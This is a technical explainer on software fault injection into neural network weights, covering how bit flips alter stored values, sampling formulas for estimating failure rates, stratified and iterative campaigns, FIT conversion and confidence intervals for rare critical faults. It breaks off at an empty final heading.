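# Random and targeted fault injection in neural network weights: sampling, sample size and worst-case resilience

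## Faults in stored weights and the two questions asked about them

Fault injection tests a system by damaging it on purpose and measuring how its behaviour changes. Hardware designers have used it on processors for decades. In a neural network, engineers usually target the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training and combines with each input to produce an answer. Each weight is stored in memory as a short string of bits. Radiation, ageing circuits, a supply voltage set too low or a deliberate attack can change one of those bits, often without warning. A fault-injection campaign imitates many such changes in software and records which ones do harm.

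Some testers inject faults to learn how often a randomly placed fault does harm. Others want to know how much harm a few faults could do in the worst possible places. The two answers can differ greatly for the same network. Neither is meaningful until the tester has defined what a fault does to a stored weight, which faults are allowed and how much change counts as harm.

### What a flipped bit does to a number

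Networks commonly train in 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For the weight 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126. The format subtracts 127 to get the actual exponent, −1, and 2⁻¹ is 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many networks in use store their weights as 8-bit integers instead. In these integers the top bit counts for −128 (two's complement), so flipping it turns 5 into −123.

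| Format | Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | top bit | −123 |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | lowest bit | 4 |

The network multiplies the stored integer by a scale factor to get the weight. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard scale factor, which is the largest magnitude the format has to cover, divided by 127. Flipping the top bit then changes the weight by about that largest magnitude, or half the full range, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by a single step. So a bit flip cannot make an 8-bit weight enormous the way it can with a 32-bit floating-point weight. The 16-bit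 floating-point format, common in language models, falls in between: flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

The effect of a flip depends on the stored value as much as on the bit position. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸, but it turns 3.0, where that bit is already 1, into roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which is effectively zero. Trained weights are mostly close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them far larger. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the weights of three image classifiers and found that the top exponent bit was always 0 and the next three were almost always 1. Flipping one of those three from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, which the network usually tolerates. In ResNet-50, one of the three classifiers,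 the top exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of the wrong answers caused by single bit flips in the weights, and the fraction bits accounted for none.

### Which faults to allow

A fault model is the tester's rule for which changes may occur. The simplest is the single bit flip, which inverts one stored bit and leaves the rest unchanged. A stuck-at fault holds a bit permanently at 0 or 1, as a broken memory cell might. Since weights do not change while a network is in use, a stuck-at fault either flips the bit or does nothing, depending on the bit's original value. Exactly half of all possible stuck-at faults therefore do nothing, so the failure rate over stuck-at faults is half the rate over flips in the same weights. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a fault-injection tool, also supports replacing a value with a fixed number or adding random noise to it.

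To inject several faults at once, the tester can either fix their number or set a bit error rate *q*, the probability that each bit flips, independently of the others. With a bit error rate, a network with *W* weights of *m* bits each has *q* · *m* · *W* flips on average, though the number varies from trial to trial. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, so a bit error rate of one in a million gives an average of between eight and nine flips per trial.

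The damage from a given bit error rate depends heavily on details of the number format that make no difference when the weights are intact. Stutz and colleagues compared two versions of an 8-bit classifier trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. With intact weights, each version misclassified fewer than 5% of test images. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, the version with a separate scale factor for each layer misclassified 5.5%, and the version with one scale factor for the whole network misclassified 86%. A shared factor has to cover the largest weight in the network, so flipping a weight's top bit changes it by that full amount, even in a layer where all the weights are small.

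Much of the literature uses a single flip per trial, even though error-correcting memory can repair single flips. Huang, Di and Li (2026) defend this choice in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a study of language models, arguing that some hardware lacks full protection and that one flip is the smallest disturbance whose spread can be studied. How well any of these rules matches real hardware is a separate question.

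### The steps of a campaign

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in its simplest form. The tester first runs the intact network on a set of test inputs and saves the outputs. Engineers call this the golden run. The tester then works from a list of faults. For stuck-at faults, each entry names a layer, a connection in that layer, a bit of the connection's weight and the value at which the bit sticks. For each entry, the program sets the bit to that value, runs all the test inputs again, compares the outputs with those of the golden run and restores the original weight. Restoring the weight keeps faults from accumulating, so each result shows the effect of a single fault.

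The comparison works only if the intact network always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so Huang and colleagues removed the randomness in their 2026 study by having the model always choose the most likely token. Any difference from the golden run then comes from the fault.

Each test input adds running time, so testers limit how many they use. Ruospo and colleagues used 37 images for a recogniser of handwritten digits and only seven for an object detector, to leave time for more faults. With so few images, the results can depend on which ones are chosen. On one of the seven, a crowded picture of horses, faults in the detector's first layer did harm noticeably more often than on the rest. A poor choice of task can also hide damage. In the language-model study, faults had little measurable effect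 on a multilingual test where the intact models scored near chance, since there was hardly any accuracy to lose.

### Where harm begins

Testers call a fault critical if the difference it causes from the golden run passes a chosen threshold. Ruospo and colleagues' 2025 study sorts faults into masked (no difference), safe (the confidence of the top answer moves by less than 5%) and unsafe (it moves by more, or the top answer changes). The object detector needed new rules, under which a fault is unsafe if the number of detected objects or a label changes, or if the position of the top-ranked object shifts by more than 5%. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure whenever the top answer differs from the golden run. Geissler and colleagues compare with the true label instead, and only on images that the intact network had classified correctly. They also count runs in which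 a value overflows to infinity or becomes undefined separately, because they reason that a running system can detect such values and stop.

Whether a fault counts as critical can depend on the criterion used. Suppose that flipping one bit changes the network's top answer on 30 of 10,000 test images. On 18 of these images, a correct answer becomes wrong. On seven, a wrong answer becomes correct, and on the other five, one wrong answer replaces another. The network now classifies 11 fewer images correctly, so its accuracy falls by 0.11 percentage points. The fault is critical if any changed answer counts, but harmless if the threshold is an accuracy loss of one percentage point.

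Some studies set no threshold and report average damage. In the 2026 language-model study, a single bit flip in a 16-bit weight while the model was processing its prompt lowered the average score of three models on HumanEval, a programming test, from 42.4% to 38.2%. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, the same kind of fault lowered the average only from 62.8% to 62.2%. Each figure pools ten random injections per test question. The average alone doesn't show whether a four-point loss came from many slightly harmful flips or from a few that ruined the output.

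### Counting the fault population

The fault population is the set of all faults that a campaign could inject under its fault model. It contains one fault per stored bit for single bit flips and two per stored bit for stuck-at faults. Even tiny networks have large fault populations. The digit recogniser of Ruospo and colleagues has about 3.3 million weights, and so about 210 million possible stuck-at faults. Testing every fault on 37 images, at 47 milliseconds per image, would take eleven and a half years on one processor, so they tested a random sample.

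With a graphics card and a smaller network, it is feasible to test every possible fault. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected all 17,174,144 stuck-at faults in ResNet-20 and ran 10,000 images for each, which took about 37 days. Testing all 141,029,376 faults in MobileNetV2, a somewhat larger classifier, took about 54 days. Exhaustive runs like these are rare and valuable because they give a true failure rate against which to check faster methods. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, reports that rate as 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2.

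Such percentages mean little unless the fault population is known. Half of the stuck-at faults in ResNet-20 change nothing, so the same network would have a failure rate of about 2.3% over bit flips. Geissler and colleagues measured 1.8% for ResNet-50, but they flipped only the sign and exponent bits, which are nine of the 32. If the fraction bits are as harmless as they observed, spreading the flips over all 32 bits would lower the rate to about 0.5%. They also counted misclassified images across all their faults, whereas the exhaustive runs classified each fault as a whole. Differences between failure rates from different papers therefore probably reflect the fault models and thresholds as well as the networks.

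Large models have too many possible faults to test exhaustively. Kimi K3, a language model whose weights appeared in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a 4-bit format for the weights, which makes about 11 trillion possible single-bit flips. At the pace of the MobileNetV2 run, some 2.6 million faults a day, testing them all would take nearly 12,000 years, even if a trial on Kimi K3 took no longer than one on MobileNetV2. Kimi K3 also activates only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so a short set of test inputs can miss a fault by never using the affected weight.

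### A mean and a maximum

Both questions from the start of this section concern the same population. Call it *F*, with *N* faults in it. Let *D*(*S*) be the damage when all the faults in a set *S* are present together, measured for instance as lost accuracy, and let *τ* be the threshold. The failure rate is the share of single faults that are critical:

*p* = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[*D*({*f*}) ≥ *τ*], summed over every fault *f* in *F*.

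The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so *p* is a mean of zeros and ones. Worst-case damage with a budget of *k* faults is

*M*(*k*) = max *D*(*S*), over every allowed set *S* of at most *k* faults from *F*.

Only some combinations of faults are allowed, because some make no sense, such as one bit stuck at both 0 and 1, and because a tester may add restrictions. Stutz and colleagues, who study both random and adversarial errors, allow the adversary one bit flip per weight and measure damage by the network's training loss on a batch of images. For random errors they use a bit error rate, so they average over random sets of flips rather than over single faults.

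The mean is a poor guide to the maximum. Suppose two networks each have a million possible faults, and the threshold for a critical fault is a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Both have 100 critical faults, so both have a failure rate of 0.01%. In the first network, each critical fault lowers accuracy by two points. In the second, 99 of them lower it by two points and the last lowers it by 90. *M*(1) is therefore 2 for the first network and 90 for the second, even though the number of critical faults is the same.

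Something close to the second case occurs in practice. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random trials on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in its 8-bit weights, or up to about 300,000 flips per trial. The model collapsed in some trials. When the researchers replayed the flips from such trials one at a time, they found cases where a single flipped bit could wreck the model on its own.

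The operator of a large fleet of devices, facing random hardware errors, needs *p*. For example, if a thousand weight faults occur across the fleet in a year and 2% of faults are critical, about 20 will do harm. A defender against an attacker who can choose the bits needs *M*(*k*), because the attacker can avoid the harmless majority. The designer of a system in which even one very bad failure is unacceptable, however unlikely, also needs *M*(*k*).

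The maximum is also much harder to compute. If no single fault is critical, then *p* is zero and *M*(1) lies below the threshold, but two faults that are harmless separately may still do damage together. ResNet-20 has 8.6 million bits, few enough to test one by one, but there are about 4 × 10³² different sets of five.

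## Uniform random sampling and the number of injections it needs

The failure rate *p* is a mean over the whole fault population, so a tester can estimate it from a sample. Under uniform sampling, a program draws *n* of the *N* possible faults without replacement, each equally likely to be chosen. It injects them one at a time and counts the critical ones. If *x* are critical, the estimate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*.

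The draw has to be uniform over faults, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the program first picks one of ResNet-20's 20 layers at random and then picks a fault inside that layer. It will pick the first layer 5% of the time, although that layer contains only 27,648 of the network's 17,174,144 stuck-at faults, or 0.16%. Faults in the first layer are then drawn about 31 times as often as they should be, and *p̂* no longer estimates *p*.

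### How many faults to draw

Engineers had long injected random subsets of faults into circuits, usually without calculating the margin of error. *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009) gave a formula for it, derived from the variance of a proportion, and many later campaigns on neural networks rely on that formula.

Each fault is scored 1 if it is critical and 0 if it is not. A single random draw has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent draws has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The program never draws the same fault twice, so the draws are not quite independent. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the variance by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). This factor equals 1 for a sample of one fault and falls to 0 when the sample is the whole population, because the average then has no sampling error.

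In a large sample, *p̂* approximately follows a normal distribution centred on *p*. It therefore lands within *t* standard deviations of *p* with a probability that depends only on *t*. The margin of error *e* is *t* standard deviations:

*e* = *t* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) )

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the formula:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) / (*t*² · *p*(1 − *p*)))

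The margin is absolute, so one percentage point is 0.01. The constant *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, 2.58 for 99% and 3.29 for 99.9%. If a tester repeated the campaign many times with fresh samples at 99% confidence, about 99% of the intervals *p̂* ± *e* would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for the random choice of faults. If every injected fault is tested on the same 37 images, the margin doesn't cover the chance that those images were unusual.

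The formula requires a value for *p*, which is the quantity the campaign is meant to measure. *p* is usually set to 0.5, because *p*(1 − *p*) reaches its maximum of 0.25 there and so gives the largest *n*. The margin will then be no wider than planned, whatever the true rate is, as long as the normal approximation holds. The approximation becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a handful of critical faults.

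For ResNet-20, with *N* = 17,174,144, *e* = 0.01, *t* = 2.58 and *p* = 0.5, *e*²(*N* − 1) is 1,717.4 and *t*² · *p*(1 − *p*) is 1.6641. Dividing the first by the second gives 1,032.04. Adding 1 and dividing *N* by the result gives 16,625 injections. At the pace of the exhaustive run, which took 37 days, these would take about 52 minutes.

### Population size, margin and confidence

As the population size *N* increases, the required sample size *n* approaches a limit of *t*² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², which is 16,641 for the settings above.

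| Fault population | Possible faults | Injections needed (*e* = 1 point, 99% confidence, *p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of ResNet-20 | 27,648 | 10,389 |
| All of ResNet-20 | 17,174,144 | 16,625 |
| All of MobileNetV2 | 141,029,376 | 16,639 |
| Single-bit flips in Kimi K3 | about 11 trillion | 16,641 |

So the trillion-parameter model, which would take thousands of years to test exhaustively, needs only 16 more injections than ResNet-20, though each one takes much longer. Population size matters only when the sample is a large part of the population, as in the first layer of ResNet-20, where the formula requires injecting more than a third of the layer's faults.

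Narrowing the margin of error increases the number of injections far more than raising the confidence level does. While *n* is a small fraction of the population, it grows with 1/*e*², so a margin ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times as many injections. For ResNet-20, a margin of 0.1 points needs 1,517,100 injections. A margin of 0.01 points needs 15,567,517, which is 91% of the population, so the tester might as well inject every fault. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% lifts the ceiling for a one-point margin only from 9,604 to 16,641.

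A one-point margin is too wide to estimate the rate of a rare event precisely. ResNet-20's true failure rate is 1.16%, and an interval from 0.16% to 2.16% would leave the answer uncertain by a factor of more than 13. In practice, the margin is narrower because the cautious choice of *p* calls for more injections than this rate requires. With 16,625 injections, the margin is 0.21 points, which is still 18% of the true rate. A tester who knew the rate in advance and wanted only a one-point margin could have stopped after about 763 injections.

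### Four campaigns checked against exhaustive runs

A network-wide rate doesn't help a designer decide which layers or bits to protect. Ruospo and colleagues (2023) therefore compared four ways of applying the formula, each with a target margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. The network-wise campaign draws one sample from all the faults in the network. The layer-wise campaign applies the formula to each layer separately.

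The other two campaigns have a separate group for each bit position in each layer, which makes 640 groups in ResNet-20 and 1,728 in MobileNetV2. In the "data-unaware" campaign, *p* is 0.5 for every group. In the "data-aware" campaign, the tester instead guesses *p* for each bit position based on the weights.

Both networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs with an accuracy of about 92%. The exhaustive runs on them supplied the true rate for every layer.

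| Campaign | ResNet-20: injections | ResNet-20: average margin per layer | MobileNetV2: injections | MobileNetV2: average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | 16,625 | 1.57 points | 16,639 | 3.28 points |
| Layer-wise | 307,650 | 0.19 points | 838,988 | 0.01 points |
| Data-unaware | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points | 14,894,400 | 0.001 points |
| Data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08 points | 778,951 | 0.008 points |

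Ruospo and colleagues drew ten samples from the first layer of ResNet-20 under each scheme. The network-wise margins of error were unacceptably wide. The layer-wise and data-unaware margins were narrower, and the data-aware margins were slightly wider than those but still under one percentage point. Across all of ResNet-20, the data-aware campaign came close to the exhaustive result for each layer while injecting 1.21% of the faults. The data-unaware campaign needed 28% because its groups are so small that sampling saves few injections. In the first layer, each bit position has 864 possible faults, and the formula requires injecting 821 of them.

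The margins in the table are interval widths averaged over layers, not distances between an estimate and the true value or margins for the whole network. The ResNet-20 margins agree with the formula, but the MobileNetV2 margins below the first row are hard to accept. The layer-wise campaign on MobileNetV2 injected about 15,500 faults per layer. At a failure rate near the network's 1.11%, this should give a margin of about 0.2 percentage points, roughly twenty times the 0.01 in the table. This discrepancy does not affect the ranking of the campaigns.

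### Do unequal faults break the formula?

Ruospo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the first row. They argue that the formula assumes a fixed number of independent Bernoulli trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same probability of success. Faults in a neural network seem to violate the equal-probability condition, since a flip in a high exponent bit is much more likely to do harm than one in the lowest fraction bit.

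They compare this to a checkpoint where police look for unbelted drivers. If the police treat all drivers alike, each is equally likely to be unbelted, but if they sort drivers by age, the likelihoods differ and the trials are no longer Bernoulli. The error margin of network-wise sampling averaged more than one percentage point per layer, so they judge that the approach "can not be considered statistically valid".

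This is right about layers but wrong about the network as a whole. In a network with two layers, for example, the first might have 1,000 possible faults, of which 500 (50%) are critical, and the second 99,000, of which 495 (0.5%) are critical. A uniform draw from all 100,000 faults then has a 995/100,000, or 0.995%, chance of picking a critical one. Every draw has this same chance as long as the results of earlier draws are unknown. The randomness comes from the draw, so the faults don't need to share a probability of being critical, and each one either is critical or isn't.

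The variance in the sample-size formula is exact even when failure rates differ between layers, because a population of zeros and ones has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of ones, however the ones are spread among layers. Similarly, stopping drivers at random gives a sound estimate of the share without seatbelts, even if young drivers skip them more often than old ones.

Ruospo and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the formula still gives overall information if the tester treats the network as a black box. Their later work uses network-wide samples to estimate the overall rate, with good results.

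A network-wide sample does not reliably estimate the rate for a single layer. Of the 16,625 injections, only about 27 fall in ResNet-20's first layer. If that layer fails at the network's average rate, 27 injections will produce no critical fault in about 73% of campaigns. A single critical fault would put the estimate at 3.7%. The margin for such a layer is about five points, compared with 0.21 points for the whole network from the same sample. The average margin of 1.57 points mostly reflects small layers with few injections.

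The small network-wise sample is enough to estimate the overall rate, but comparing layers requires a sample of adequate size from each. Dividing a fault population into groups in this way is older than its use on neural networks. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) worked on the statistics for fault-tolerant computers in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*.

### Guessing *p* from the weights

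The data-aware campaign saves injections by replacing the cautious 0.5 with something closer to the truth. The guess comes from the weights alone, before any injection. For each bit position *i*, the program calculates how far a flip moves a weight on average:

*D*(*i*) = *D*₀₁(*i*) · *f*₀(*i*) + *D*₁₀(*i*) · *f*₁(*i*)

Here *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the shares of weights in which the bit is 0 and 1. *D*₀₁ is the average change when a 0 becomes a 1, and *D*₁₀ the average change in the other direction. Ruospo and colleagues assume that larger changes do harm more often, so they rescale the distances to run from 0 to 0.5:

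*p*(*i*) = 0.5 · (*D*(*i*) − *D*min) / (*D*max − *D*min)

Flipping the top exponent bit can change a weight by a factor of 10³⁸. Including such outliers in the scale would shrink all the other distances to nearly zero, so the method excludes the outliers and gives them a *p* of 0.5 directly.

The resulting campaign spreads injections very unevenly across bit positions. In ResNet-20's largest layers, each bit position has 73,728 possible faults, and a position with *p* = 0.5 needs 13,577 injections, while the whole layer gets 16,563. Only one of the 32 positions can therefore have *p* = 0.5, presumably the top exponent bit. The other 31 share the remaining 2,986 injections, fewer than 100 each on average.

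The exhaustive runs suggest that this was worthwhile. In a later paper, Ruospo and colleagues report that the lowest 20 bit positions of ResNet-20 and the lowest 23 of MobileNetV2 contained no critical faults. They also put the failure rate of the top exponent bit close to 50%. The rate must be somewhat lower for ResNet-20, because its overall rate of 1.16% would put the top exponent bit at only 37% even if every critical fault were in that position.

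The concentration also explains why the data-aware campaign had narrower margins than the layer-wise one in these layers, with almost the same number of injections (16,563 against 16,524). A uniform draw within a layer puts only about 516 injections on the top exponent bit. If that bit accounts for all the harm, the data-aware campaign reduces the layer's margin from about 0.21 points to 0.03.

The tester must then weight each group's critical-fault rate by the group's share of the layer's possible faults. Dividing total critical faults by total injections would overestimate the layer's rate, at about 30%, because the worst bit is overrepresented in the sample.

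A wrong guess does not bias the estimate, since the draw within each group is still uniform, but it can ruin the margin. If the guess is *g* and the true rate is *p*, the actual margin is roughly

*e* · √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*g*(1 − *g*)) )

If the guessed rate for one bit position is 0.1%, the formula gives 66 injections for a margin of one percentage point. With those 66 injections, the margin is actually 3.1 points if the true rate is 1% and 6.9 points if it is 5%. A guess that is too high only leads to more injections than necessary.

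Worse, the tester may not notice that the guess was too low. At a true rate of 1%, about half of all samples of 66 contain no critical fault, and putting *p̂* = 0 into the margin formula gives a margin of zero. The rescaling also assigns *p* = 0 to the bit with the smallest distance, so the formula gives a sample size of zero for that bit. This is harmless for the lowest fraction bit of a 32-bit number, but in another number format or an unfamiliar network, a tester would want a minimum sample in every group.

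### Updating *p* as results arrive

A tester can use early results, rather than a guess, to choose the size of the next sample. Engineers at the Universitat Politècnica de València applied this idea to a model of the LEON3 processor. Their dataset, *Robustness assessment through iterative statistical fault injection* (2018), contains exhaustive bit-flip results and scripts that simulate three kinds of campaign, based on a conservative sample size, the margin of error or the time available. According to Ruospo and colleagues, the approach cut the LEON3 experiments from 23 days to 27 hours.

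Ruospo and colleagues adapted iterative sampling to neural networks. The first round assumes *p* = 0.5 and a loose margin of error, such as five percentage points. The program then calculates *p̂* and the actual margin from the results. If the margin is too wide, it recalculates the sample size using *p̂*, injects the additional faults, pools them with the earlier ones and checks again. In one run on ResNet-20 with a target margin of one point, the first 670 injections gave 1.32% ± 1.14. The campaign stopped after another 206 injections brought the estimate to 1.28% ± 0.98. The true rate, 1.16%, was well inside the interval.

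The remaining choice is how fast to tighten the margin between rounds. The LEON3 method halves it each time. Ruospo and colleagues instead set the next margin by a curve:

*e*next = *k* · *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *e*goal, where *k* = 4 · (*ê*/3 − *e*goal)

Here *ê* is the margin just measured. Once *ê*/3 is no larger than the goal, the program uses the goal as its next target. The curve also sets a target close to the goal when *p̂* is near 0 or 1, because few extra injections are needed. When *p̂* is near 0.5, the target is *ê*/3.

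In a run with a target margin of 0.1 percentage points, the first round gave 1.24% ± 0.67. The curve gave a next margin of about 0.106 points, and the campaign took two rounds and 72,506 injections. The halving method took four rounds and 84,731 injections.

| Target margin for ResNet-20 | Fixed sample, *p* = 0.5 | Iterative, halving | Iterative, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,625 | not compared | 980 |
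| 0.1 points | 1,517,100 | 80,734 | 69,959 |
| 0.01 points | 15,567,517 | 5,359,619 | 5,255,416 |

The iterative figures are averages over ten runs. The savings of around 95% in the first two rows hold if the tester wants only the target margin, but the fixed sample of 16,625 is more precise, with a margin of 0.21 points, while the iterative campaign stops just below 1 point. Nearly all of the saving comes from not exceeding the target precision, and the curve is only modestly better than halving.

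The iterative campaigns also appear to stop slightly too soon. A tester who knew that the true rate was 1.16% would plan about 76,000 injections for a margin of 0.1 percentage points, 9% more than the iterative average. A campaign that underestimates *p* also underestimates its margin and so stops early. Repeatedly checking the results to decide when to stop can therefore push the real confidence level below the nominal 99%.

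To estimate layer-by-layer rates in ResNet-20 with a one-point margin, the iterative method needed 15,416 injections, compared with 307,650 for the fixed sample and 201,079 for the data-aware one. For MobileNetV2, Ruospo and colleagues report a reduction of 99.71%, but they compare the 41,891 iterative injections with the 14.9 million of the bit-by-bit campaign. Compared with the layer-wise campaign, which also estimates layer-by-layer rates, the reduction is 95%, as in ResNet-20.

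The iterative campaign's advantage over the fixed one shrinks for small populations and very narrow margins. With a target margin of 0.01 points, both campaigns had to inject over 99% of the 55,296 possible faults in one MobileNetV2 layer. In another layer with a similar failure rate but 26 million possible faults, the iterative campaign injected about 24% and the fixed one 86%.

Starting from a good guess can also take fewer injections than iterating. At the same 0.01-point target, the data-aware method needed 11.5 million injections across ResNet-20's layers and the iterative method needed 14.0 million. Bires and colleagues found the same ranking for ResNet8's weights at a one-point target, with 753,050 injections for the data-aware method and 1,043,629 for the iterative one. They add that nobody can predict in advance how many injections an iterative campaign will need in total.

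### From a failure rate to failures per hour

The failure rate is the chance of harm once a fault has occurred. An operator usually wants to know how often harm will occur, which also depends on the hardware:

failures per hour = faults per hour × *p*

Hardware engineers usually measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. ASIL-D, the strictest level of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, allows a chip fewer than 10 FIT from such errors (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*).

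Li and colleagues (2017) injected 3,000 random faults into each type of buffer in a chip designed to run neural networks. Faults in the buffers for filter weights changed the top answer of AlexNet, an image classifier, in 3.17% of trials. For ConvNet, a much shallower network, the figure was 66.37%. The resulting failure rates were 3.00 and 62.74 FIT (failures per billion hours). Dividing each rate by its percentage gives the same hardware fault rate, about 94.5 faults per billion hours. On identical hardware, failures from these buffers therefore take up less than a third of the whole chip's allowed failure rate with AlexNet, but reach about six times that limit with ConvNet.

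The sampling error carries over to the FIT rate. With 3,000 injections, the 95% margin on AlexNet's 3.17% is about 0.6 percentage points, so its 3.00 FIT could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6, not counting uncertainty in the hardware rate.

Both factors must also refer to the same kind of event. ResNet-20's 1.16% is a rate over stuck-at faults, half of which leave the bit unchanged, so multiplying it by the hourly number of actual bit flips would give half the correct answer.

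Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, applied the calculation to a single run of a network. They injected over two million faults per network into a circuit-level model of the accelerator and combined the results with published fault rates for its flip-flops, the small circuits that hold data between steps. They left out stored weights because they assumed that error correction protects the memory.

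The smallest version of the accelerator would occupy 12% of a typical chip for self-driving cars, so its share of the 10 FIT limit is 1.2 FIT. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, that allows one wrong answer in about 10¹⁶ runs. None of the four versions tested met its limit.

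## Confidence intervals when critical faults are rare

A few tens of thousands of injections are enough to measure a failure rate near 1%. In a network with good protection against faults, the rate can be far lower, and a margin of one percentage point then gives little information about it. For example, an interval from 0 to 1% contains both a true rate of 0.001% and a rate 900 times higher. When a campaign finds only one critical fault, or none, the normal approximation behind the usual margin of error is also inaccurate.

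### Absolute and relative margins

For rare faults, a relative margin is more useful. It is a share *r* of the rate itself, so *e* = *r* · *p*. In a sample much smaller than the fault population, *e*² = *t*² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Substituting *r* · *p* for *e* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *t*² · (1 − *p*) / (*r*² · *p*)

Estimating a critical-fault rate of one in a million to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes 3.84 / (0.01 × 0.000001), or about 384 million injections. At the pace of the exhaustive MobileNetV2 run, that would take nearly five months.

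| True failure rate | Injections for ±10% (relative, 95% confidence) | Critical faults expected in 16,625 injections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,500 | 1,663 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 166 |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 1.7 |
| 0.0001% | 384 million | 0.02 |

Multiplying *n* by *p* gives the expected number of critical faults in such a campaign. For small *p* this is about *t*²/*r*², which does not depend on the rate. A margin of ±10% requires about 384 critical faults, and ±50% requires about 15. A campaign that finds only four critical faults therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, even with a million injections.

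In a small network, the required sample can exceed the whole population before the finite-population correction. If one fault in a million were critical, ResNet-20 would have only 17 critical faults among its 17.2 million. Even with the correction, estimating that rate to within ±10% of its value would take 16.4 million injections, so testing every fault would take little more work.

### One critical fault in 1,000 injections

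Suppose a campaign injects 1,000 faults and finds one critical fault, so *p̂* is 0.1%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.001 × 0.999/1,000), or 0.196 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, which includes negative failure rates that are impossible.

The trouble is that the normal interval takes the spread of *p̂* from *p̂* itself, which here rests on a single event. Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every value of *p* that satisfies

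|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *t* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

The spread now comes from the candidate value *p*. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(*x* + *t*²/2)/(*n* + *t*²) ± *t*√*n*/(*n* + *t*²) · √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *t*²/(4*n*) )

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the critical-fault rate at which a campaign would find *x* or fewer critical faults only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a campaign would find *x* or more only 2.5% of the time.

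| 95% interval for 1 critical fault in 1,000 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.10% | 0.30% |
| Wilson | 0.02% | 0.56% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.003% | 0.56% |

The normal interval's upper limit is the more dangerous error, since it is only about half as high as the other two.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated campaigns in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the normal interval's coverage is erratic. At a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. With 591 trials, a campaign that finds one event gets an upper limit just above 0.5%. One more trial lowers that limit to just below 0.5%, so the intervals from all campaigns with exactly one event, about 15% of the total, miss the true rate. Coverage recovers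 as the sample grows, then falls again, to 85.2% at 954 trials.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. For samples above 40, they recommend the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. This advice is less suitable for rare faults, because the Agresti–Coull interval can also fall below zero. For one critical fault in 1,000, it runs from −0.04% to 0.62%.

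The lower limit of Wilson's interval for a single event is about 0.1765/*n*. If the true rate is just below that, the interval from every campaign that finds a critical fault will exclude it, and coverage falls to 83.8%. Brown and colleagues correct this by lowering the limit to 0.051/*n*, which is 0.005% in the example. A safety claim usually depends on the upper limit, and Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice for that purpose because it guarantees coverage there and is no wider here.

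### No critical faults at all

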